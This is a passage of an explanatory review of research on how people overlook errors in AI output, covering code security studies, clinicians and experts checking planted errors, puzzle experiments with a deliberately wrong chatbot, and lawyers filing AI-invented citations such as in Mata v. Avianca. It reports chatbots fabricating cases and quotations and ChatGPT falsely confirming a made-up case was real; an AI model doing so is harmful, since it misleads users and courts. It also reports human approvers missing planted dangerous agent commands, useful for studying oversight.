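Code that works when programmers test it may still be insecure. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 participants, mostly students, worked on five security-related programming tasks. Of these, 33 had an assistant based on OpenAI's early code model Codex and 14 had no AI, but everyone could search the web. The researchers examined the finished code for flaws and did not plant any errors.

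The group with AI produced fewer secure solutions on four of the five tasks. In one task, participants had to add a student's name and age to a database. Twelve of the 33 participants with AI (about 36%) wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with 1 of 14 (7%) in the other group. SQL injection is an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary input field.

Participants with AI also rated their solutions as more secure on average, although the solutions were often less secure. One participant said of an encryption key, "I'll trust my AI for now". Those who trusted the AI least tended to write the most secure code.

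When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and controlled for experience, the difference in security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), so the study is less conclusive than its reputation might suggest. It also used Codex, which is long out of date.

Other studies have not consistently found that AI makes code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of them. Sandoval and colleagues found that 58 students with Codex wrote more working code, with at most 10% more critical security bugs. Asare and colleagues found that Copilot made code written by 25 students and professionals more secure on harder problems but made no significant difference on easier ones.

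Mousavi and colleagues had 44 professional developers do one task with Copilot and another without it. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot, so this measure could not have shown whether Copilot made the code less secure. The counts of individual flaws were similar in the two groups. On the connection task, for example, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it used an outdated security protocol or did not specify a version.

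Most developers did not recognize that their code was insecure, although the researchers had told them that security would count. After the tasks, developers acknowledged insecure code in 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across these studies, the evidence that developers are overconfident about security is therefore more consistent than the evidence that AI causes the overconfidence.

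### Why the miss rates differ

| Study | Participants and task | Items with errors | Instructions | Errors missed or followed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers approving commands | One planted per session | Not told what the test measured | 86% missed | Not reported |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors editing replies to patients | 4 of 18, planted | Review and edit the drafts | About 67% missed | Not reported |
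| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors diagnosing cases | 3 of 6, planted, for half the doctors | AI advice optional, after a 20-hour course | No rate; reasoning score 14 points lower | Not reported |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 experts checking scores for videos | 34 of 120, planted | Told to verify, not copy | 56% missed | 10% |
| Virk and Liu | 10 business staff reviewing data analyses | All 8, the AI's own | Warned, with a bonus for finding flaws | No overall rate; 50% to 100% for the flaws described above | Some, not counted |
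| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians answering dermatology questions | About 1 in 8, the AI's own | Judge whether the sources support the answer | 35% gave up a right answer | Not reported |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists diagnosing cases | 4 to 7 of 20, the AI's own | Give a diagnosis | 25% to 80% matched the AI | Not reported |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors seeing simulated patients | The AI's own | Free to use or ignore the AI | 56% matched the AI, 39% when they couldn't see it | Not reported |
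| Perry and colleagues | 47 people, mostly students, writing code | The AI's and their own | Told the tasks concerned security | No rate; 36% left an SQL injection flaw, 7% without AI | Not applicable |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 developers writing code | All solutions insecure | Told that security would count | 93% did not say their code was insecure, 82% without AI | Not applicable |

*Studies of how people handle errors in AI output.*

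The measures in the table differ. Doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues had to correct the text of a reply, while experts in the study by Dong and colleagues only had to register disagreement. The 35% in the study by Chanda and colleagues covers only physicians who already had the right answer, and they had the best chance of resisting a wrong one.

The size of the error explains some of the spread. The figures from Dong and colleagues are the clearest evidence, because the same experts judged small and large errors in the same material. But an error with serious consequences may not look large. The draft that attributed a child's emergency to a stomach bug read like sensible advice, and its fault was an omission. Virk and Liu's participants also overlooked missing steps more often than faulty ones. *For the record* (2026), a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, likewise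 concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because a reader has to recognize what isn't there.

Expertise helps when it covers the point in question. One teaching video in the study by Dong and colleagues placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted this error when they worked alone, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. In the database task set by Perry and colleagues, participants with security experience copied 7% of the AI's outputs into their code, and those without it copied 25%. On two other tasks, the two groups' rates were nearly the same. Expertise isn't enough on its own, since doctors checking the kind of messages they routinely answer still missed two-thirds of the errors. None of these studies gave the same planted errors to experts and novices, which would be the best way to measure how much expertise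 helps.

A general warning seems to have limited value. The experts who were told to verify missed more than half of the planted errors, and Virk and Liu's participants did poorly even with both a warning and a bonus. Neither study had a group that received no warning, so participants might have done even worse without one.

Warnings about particular cases may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate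 the effects of the two cues, and the ratings would be less useful for an error that all the models make.

The number of items already seen could explain the very high miss rate on permission prompts. Testers who had answered 50 prompts before the dangerous one had seen only apparently harmless commands, whereas 28% of the AI scores that Dong and colleagues showed their experts were wrong. By the threshold formula given earlier, if a missed error matters as much as a needless objection, a checker who meets one error in 51 items needs about 19 times as much evidence before objecting as one who meets errors in 28% of items. But missing a command that could destroy data matters much more than objecting needlessly, so the checker should object on much less evidence than that.

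In Anthropic's test, the sessions with low error rates were also long, so the test can't show whether testers were tired or had learned to expect harmless commands. Shorter sessions might reduce tiredness but would do less to change that expectation.

### From miss rates to errors at work

The number of errors that go uncaught at work depends on these miss rates, how often the AI makes errors, and later checks. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 AI-drafted replies and its doctors miss two-thirds of the errors. If 22% of drafts contain an error, as in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, about 147 faulty replies go out. If 1% do, about 7 go out. Even if the lower error rate made doctors so complacent that they missed 90% of errors, only 9 faulty replies would go out.

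Researchers also choose which errors to plant. Dong and colleagues excluded errors that experts could not verify from the video, and Anthropic used commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous. The mistakes in a good model's output may be subtler, so people may miss more of them than the experiments suggest.

Later checks reduce the number of errors, but they help less if they tend to miss the same errors as earlier checks. In the experiment with permission prompts, the automated check let through 116 dangerous commands. Testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. At that rate, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only 6. Requiring both the automated check and a human to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

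Software tests can miss the same problems as the person who writes them. One participant in the study by Perry and colleagues asked the AI for code to sign a message, wrote tests to check that it worked, and submitted it when it passed. The code was insecure, but the tests did not cover security. An AI's review of its own code can also miss problems. When Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to review its earlier code for security, it corrected 13 of 14 uses of an outdated or unspecified protocol but did not address several missing protections in the Gmail task.

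Human review can work well in some settings. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer who heard the conversation or has a recording can compare the note with what people said, which is probably easier than judging whether a diagnosis is right.

People can also miss many of an AI's errors and still do better work with it than without it. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% after seeing the AI's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

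## Experiments on why people accept wrong suggestions

Experiments with planted errors show that people, even professionals working in their own field, miss many of an AI's mistakes, but these experiments rarely show why. Other researchers have looked for causes by changing one condition at a time, such as the time limit, the reward for a right answer or the explanation that comes with the AI's advice. Most of their participants were students or people recruited online.

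### A chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 participants made 9,593 attempts at reasoning puzzles. In each of the seven puzzles used, the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

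Some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside the puzzle and could consult it if they wished. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. Either way, it sounded confident and added a short explanation.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory. The 121 participants without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 with access to a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

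With half of the answers wrong (e = 0.5), the formulas given earlier yield

A = 0.5 × 0.927 + 0.5 × 0.798 ≈ 0.86

eb/A = (0.5 × 0.798)/0.86 ≈ 0.46

Participants therefore accepted about 86% of the answers they asked for, and about 46% of the accepted answers were wrong. Their checking made little difference, since 50% would have been wrong if they had accepted everything. Their discrimination was 13 percentage points, and their sensitivity was about 0.6, compared with a sensitivity of about 1.1 for the experts who checked AI scores for teaching videos.

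The 80% follow rate overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give without it. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points, which would mean that only about a third of the wrong answers they followed replaced a right answer they would have reached alone.

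Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and "cognitive offloading" as using the tool while continuing to think. Across the three experiments, people who received a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, which the researchers count as surrender. People rejected the answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, which the researchers count as offloading, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

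This classification relies on final answers, not on what people were thinking, so someone who worked through the puzzle, reached the tempting answer and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered.

### Fluent and confident text

Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so examine them less. Their experiments can't test this, because all the chatbot's answers were fluent and confident. A better test is to give people the same recommendation with and without a persuasive explanation.

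In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 real proposals for improving access to health care. The proposals came from a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal should advance. Depending on the condition, they worked without AI, saw GPT-4's verdict to pass or reject the proposal, or saw the verdict with a written rationale.

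Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision GPT-4 recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding a rationale to the verdict made them more likely to comply but did not improve their decisions. An earlier account of the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), found that the rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual criteria. On criteria that called for personal judgment, the rationale raised compliance by 12 percentage points.

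A newer version of the paper, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports the effect on wrong decisions. Evaluators who saw a rationale were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, including mistaken ones. As a result, they rejected substantially more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance. They were also less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was wrong.

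The rationale also had a benefit. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology company Okoone, reports that evaluators who saw the rationale advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An organization can drop a weak proposal later, but it may never hear again about a good one it rejected.

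Okoone also reports that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54% for those who never saw its verdict. If these figures are right, seeing the verdict affected overall agreement much more than adding the rationale did.

The two versions of the study differ on whether the rationale removed the benefit of AI altogether. The 2025 conference paper reports that people made better decisions with AI than alone, whether or not the AI explained its verdict. The newer version reports an improvement only when the AI gave its verdict without an explanation. In both versions, the measure of quality is the panel's opinion, since nobody knows which of the rejected proposals would have succeeded.

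The experiment is good evidence that explanations can increase acceptance without increasing accuracy. It is weaker evidence that fluency is the cause, because explanations also give people reasons, some of which may be sound. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to present the same reasons in both polished and clumsy prose.

The kind of explanation also affects how often people accept wrong suggestions. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed 62.0% of incorrect recommendations when the AI gave no explanation, 62.5% when it showed which features of the case had influenced its recommendation, and 70.9% when it showed the outcomes it predicted.

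### Saved effort, time pressure, trust and confidence

Accepting an answer takes less work than checking it, so people who dislike mental effort might accept more answers. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people who said they enjoyed thinking hard consulted the chatbot less often. When they did consult it, they were not reliably less likely to follow it in that experiment, but they were when the researchers pooled all three experiments. People with higher scores on a two-minute intelligence test were much less likely to follow wrong answers, which suggests that ability matters as well as effort.

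The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people by giving about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a puzzle without the chatbot, but it did not make people follow more of the chatbot's wrong answers (see table).

| Experiment and condition | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
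| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

*Follow rates among people who consulted the chatbot, from Shaw and Nave.*

Time pressure seems to have hurt performance mostly by making it harder for people to find a better answer, rather than by making them more willing to accept errors. In the pooled analysis, people under time pressure who received a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than people without a time limit. They rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 13.8% of the time, about 8 points more.

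The evidence on trust is stronger but only correlational. In the first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot and believed it had helped them.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their own answers. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people reported their confidence after every puzzle, and it did not differ significantly between puzzles where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong.

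These results don't show whether greater confidence leads people to stop checking. People rated their confidence after answering, so accepting the chatbot's answer may have made them more confident, rather than the reverse.

### Payment and feedback

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid 238 of 450 online participants 20 cents for each right answer, along with an entry in a $20 lottery. They also told these participants after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The follow rate fell from 80.0% to 57.7% on the AI's wrong answers but rose slightly on its correct ones, so people became more selective about which answers they followed.

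Payment and feedback also raised accuracy on the one puzzle that each person did without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. A wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points without payment and feedback and by about 19 points with them. The comparison is imprecise because it uses a single puzzle per person, but it gives no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from bad advice.

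The researchers introduced payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Payment gives people a reason to check, and feedback lets them discover, after a few puzzles, that the chatbot is often wrong. At work, people usually have a reason to be right but often don't learn whether they were.

### Is it sensible to follow a usually reliable tool?

People who use a usually reliable tool will sometimes accept its errors without necessarily being careless. Shaw and Nave did not tell participants that the chatbot had been set to fail. Outside the laboratory, chatbots are right far more than half the time on short puzzles, and participants in the first two experiments got no feedback that would have corrected the expectation that this one would be as reliable.

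Under the threshold formula given earlier, if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as objecting to a correct one, someone who expects 10% of answers to be wrong should require nine times as much evidence before objecting as someone who expects 50%. Participants may have used a threshold that was reasonable given how accurate they believed the chatbot to be.

Following this chatbot did people little harm on balance. In the first experiment, average accuracy was about 51% with access to it, compared with 46% without. The chatbot was wrong half the time but still slightly better at these puzzles than the average participant. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

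Given this objection, a high follow rate on wrong answers isn't enough by itself to show that people are behaving unreasonably. But the objection doesn't fully excuse the participants. They could have checked the answers with simple arithmetic, and those who received payment and feedback rejected many more of the wrong ones.

### Advice that was almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out this explanation by using a model that was nearly always wrong on the kind of question they asked. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from the model, Step 3.5 Flash.

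In some conditions, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
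| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, automatic advice, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, automatic advice, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

*Share of questions that people declined to answer or answered correctly, from Marcoccia and colleagues.*

In the unpaid conditions of the last three experiments, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly and those with AI 9.2%. So besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the advice led some to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

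Only the second experiment measured confidence. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 among people without AI and 75.9 among those with it. News coverage has sometimes combined figures from different experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* pairs this rise in confidence with a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. In the second experiment, those answers fell from 17% to 1%.

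Payment made people with AI somewhat more careful. In the third experiment, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Their accuracy and willingness to say "I don't know" stayed well below those of people without AI. The results did not support Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that payment would do less to make people decline questions when AI was available.

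Following the advice was a bad strategy in this experiment, but participants did not necessarily have reason to know that. They did not know which model they were using or that the researchers had chosen questions it would get wrong. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models could reasonably have expected good advice about a film.

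Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so they should have answered whenever they thought they were more than 50% likely to be right. Those with AI rated their confidence at 73.5, so by their own estimate they were usually right to answer. Those without AI rated theirs at 37.7 but still declined only 21% of questions. Participants with AI acted more consistently with their confidence, but that confidence was much less accurate.

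The results therefore point to misplaced confidence in the AI's answers more than to a general refusal to admit ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people would still rarely say "I don't know" after seeing the model fail, nor did they test a model that was usually right.

### Whether better AI makes people check less

If people adjust their checking to a tool's quality, they should check a better tool less. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment with professional recruiters that HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* revisits. He randomly gave recruiters AI recommendations of higher or lower quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, were more inclined to accept its recommendations automatically, and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker AI.

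The lower accuracy is the more troubling result, because it means that reduced effort more than cancelled the advantage of better recommendations. This may not happen with other tools. The AI in this experiment recommended candidates and did not draft text, so it is closer to a risk score than to a chatbot.

Rare errors also make it harder for an employer to motivate people to check. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that this motivation can become more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose each check costs $1 of an employee's time and always reveals any error. Finding one error then costs an average of $10 if 10% of outputs are wrong, and $100 if 1% are. Thorough checking is still worthwhile if a missed error would cost thousands of dollars, but an employee who finds nothing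 in 99 checks out of 100 may reasonably doubt that it is worth the effort.

### Asking writers for their reasons

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a way to make people more selective about AI suggestions. Students in a data science course at an American university had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. Of the flawed ones, one cited an invented or misapplied theory, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed an unsuitable structure. A note on the screen warned that AI can make mistakes.

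The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to decide whether to accept each suggestion, and 64 to do the same and write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision with written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Discrimination | 16 points | 45 points |
| Share of accepted suggestions that were flawed | 45% | 32% |

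*Results from Tao and colleagues. The last two rows follow from the acceptance rates.*

Writing reasons reduced students' acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 points. Their acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. Sensitivity, a signal detection measure of how well students told sound suggestions from flawed ones, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3, so they were not simply objecting more.

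Requiring separate decisions doesn't seem to have helped by itself. In another group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Among those who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% still accepted all eight. With written reasons, 16% did, although the difference from the separate-decision group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). This suggests that people were mainly avoiding the effort of thinking rather than clicking.

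Students who accepted flawed suggestions often gave reasons of only a few words, such as "it's reasonable". Some students rejected a suggestion without noticing what was wrong with it. Of 24 students who rejected the invented theory because it contradicted or did not suit their proposal, 18 gave no other reason. These 18 might have accepted an equally fictitious theory that supported their argument. Only 14 students who rejected the invented theory mentioned a factual problem.

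Tao and colleagues can't tell whether writing reasons helped because students had to explain themselves or because they spent longer on the task. Students may also have taken the request for a reason as a hint that some suggestions were bad. If the hint had made them generally suspicious, they would probably have accepted fewer sound suggestions too, but it could instead have prompted them to read everything more closely.

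Among students who did not accept everything, the extra care raised the median time for all eight decisions from about two minutes to about five, or roughly 22 seconds more per suggestion. That may be reasonable for eight comments on a proposal, but not for the hundreds of code completions a programmer sees in a week. The researchers did not measure whether the revised proposals were better.

### From puzzles to professional work

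Professionals might follow wrong suggestions more or less often than people answering the puzzles and film questions. They usually know the subject, can open the source documents and have more at stake than 10 or 20 cents. But a consultant may need hours to check an analysis, while a puzzle-solver can check an answer within a minute or two. A professional who has used a good tool for months may also have stopped expecting errors.

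Students revising their own proposals are closer to professionals working with an AI draft, but their work was ungraded and half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce. Tao and colleagues therefore warn against using their acceptance rates to estimate acceptance in practice, and treat only the difference between the groups as meaningful.

Experience and rewards do not remove the problem, as *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (HBS AI Institute, 2026) notes about the consultants who worked on the Kleding case. In the screening experiment by Lane and colleagues, the AI's verdicts and rationales had similar effects on 72 experts and 156 other evaluators. However, the experts were MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers, and not necessarily specialists in the technology under review.

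These experiments are therefore better for identifying what changes people's behavior than for predicting how many errors a profession will accept. Persuasive explanations plausibly make professionals more compliant too, and having to give reasons plausibly makes them more selective. The 80% follow rate is less likely to apply to professionals, since it fell to 58% among people who received small payments and feedback while solving the same puzzles.

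## Lawyers using drafted text: experiments and court records

Lawyers have stronger reasons to check AI output than the students and online participants in most experiments. They sign what they file, courts can punish them for false statements, and opponents look for their mistakes. Much of what they write is also easy to check, because legal arguments rely on citations that show where to find earlier judgments. Even so, a public database lists more than 2,300 cases in which lawyers, people representing themselves and occasionally judges appear to have relied on material that AI made up.

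### Which false citations a search can catch

A chatbot can write a citation with a plausible case name, court and page number without consulting any record of real cases. It can also attach an invented quotation to a real case, or cite a real case for something the court never decided. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified five types of error in US court filings. The researchers planted errors of each type in excerpts from real appeal briefs and added some false, AI-written case summaries. They then tested whether AI models with web search and a free case database could find the errors.

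| Error | How to find it | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation | Over 80% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | Look up the citation and compare the names | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | Open a version with official page numbers | 53% |
| The quotation is false | Search the text of the judgment | 95% |
| The case does not support the claim | Read the judgment | 83% |

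*Types of citation error in the study by Liu and colleagues.*

A lawyer who runs only a quick database search to check that each case exists will catch the first two types but miss false quotations and misrepresented judgments, because in those the citation leads to a real case with the right name.

Free databases are incomplete, so a failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented. The test included 132 correct citations that the free database did not contain. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. Overall, only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error, so a lawyer checking its flags would often be investigating sound citations.

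AI can also invent facts about the case itself. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Searching published judgments would not catch this kind of error, because the evidence is in the trial record.

Invented citations were the most common error in court cases up to December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations, according to Social Science Space. As with the Deloitte reports, this may be partly because invented sources are the easiest errors to expose. In February 2026 a US federal appeals court observed that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

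### Error rates in legal research tools

Legal publishers sell research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database for relevant documents, then gives them to a language model along with the user's question. This should reduce the number of invented cases, but the model's answers can still misstate what the documents contain.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three such tools on 202 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated 43% of the time, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders.

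A quick search would not have caught many of the errors. One answer from the Westlaw tool described *Robers v. United States* as a US Supreme Court ruling that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The case is real, but the court held the opposite. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned another judge's opinion in a real case.

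The 17% to 33% figures are rates per answer, not per citation. The Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more room for a mistake. Some questions were meant to be difficult, and 11% contained a false assumption about the law. However, error rates were also high on ordinary research questions.

These results are also old. Magesh and colleagues ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterward, so the rates should not be used for current products. Lawyers still get into trouble with such tools, however. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

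In a more recent test of general chatbots, Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.2% for the best GPT-4o model in 2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one error at GPT-4o's error rate, and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and those cases are less famous, so they take longer to verify.

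### Drafting experiments with law students

Whether these errors reach a court depends on how well users check the tools' output. In an early experiment by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 60 law students at the University of Minnesota completed four drafting tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

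*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools in a randomized trial with 127 law students. The students completed six tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analyzing a complaint. They worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves real sources.

Both tools improved the overall quality of the work on four of the six tasks. The gains were about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Productivity also rose on five tasks, by a statistically significant 50% to 130%.

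In the 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using o1-preview submitted work with some hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI submitted roughly as many as students without AI. Vincent AI probably produced fewer invented sources to catch, so this result doesn't show that its users were better at checking.

A draft with few invented sources can still be inaccurate. Vincent AI did little to improve accuracy scores and lowered them on one task, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Overall scores rose partly because clarity, organization and professionalism improved.

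Stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise their work, according to a summary of Schwarcz's research in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* (AI and the Future of Law). The summary suggests fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to AI as possible causes. A bad edit is also more likely to replace something that was already right when the writer is strong.

Unlike practicing lawyers, the students in these trials had no clients and no opponents looking for their mistakes. Court records show what can happen in real cases.

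### Mata v. Avianca

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first high-profile case of a lawyer citing judgments invented by AI, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late.

One of Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for cases to help him oppose dismissal. He was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so a colleague signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023. The colleague did not check the citations. Several of the cases did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

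Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find some of the cases. Mata's lawyers did not withdraw them. The court could not find the cases either, and in April it ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed what they presented as excerpts from the judgments, but ChatGPT had written these too.

The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it had answered yes. He told the court that he could not find the case himself but assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. He made that assumption because he had not realized that ChatGPT could make up a case.

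In May, the lawyers admitted using ChatGPT, after Judge Kevin Castel had ordered them to explain why he should not punish them. On June 22, he fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to the real judges named as authors in the invented judgments. He said the outcome might have been quite different if they had told the truth when Avianca first questioned the cases.

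The lawyers had at least four chances to stop the error: when one did the research, when the other signed the brief, when Avianca objected, and when the court asked for copies. Overreliance on a tool they did not understand could explain the first two failures. It less easily explains the later ones, because by then others had told them the cases could not be found.

Checking also failed after the judgment. Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his opinion, with a warning not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, the two main US legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, still imported the text and added links to its citations, which pointed to other fake cases. They removed the text within a few days.

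### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, has collected such cases since April 2025 in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It excludes cases where only an opponent made the accusation, and it does not capture false citations that lawyers found and removed before filing.

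The database grew from 712 cases in December 2025 (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) to 2,184 by October 10, 2026, of which 1,492 were from the United States. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 on November 23. The US count is high partly because US court records are easier to search.

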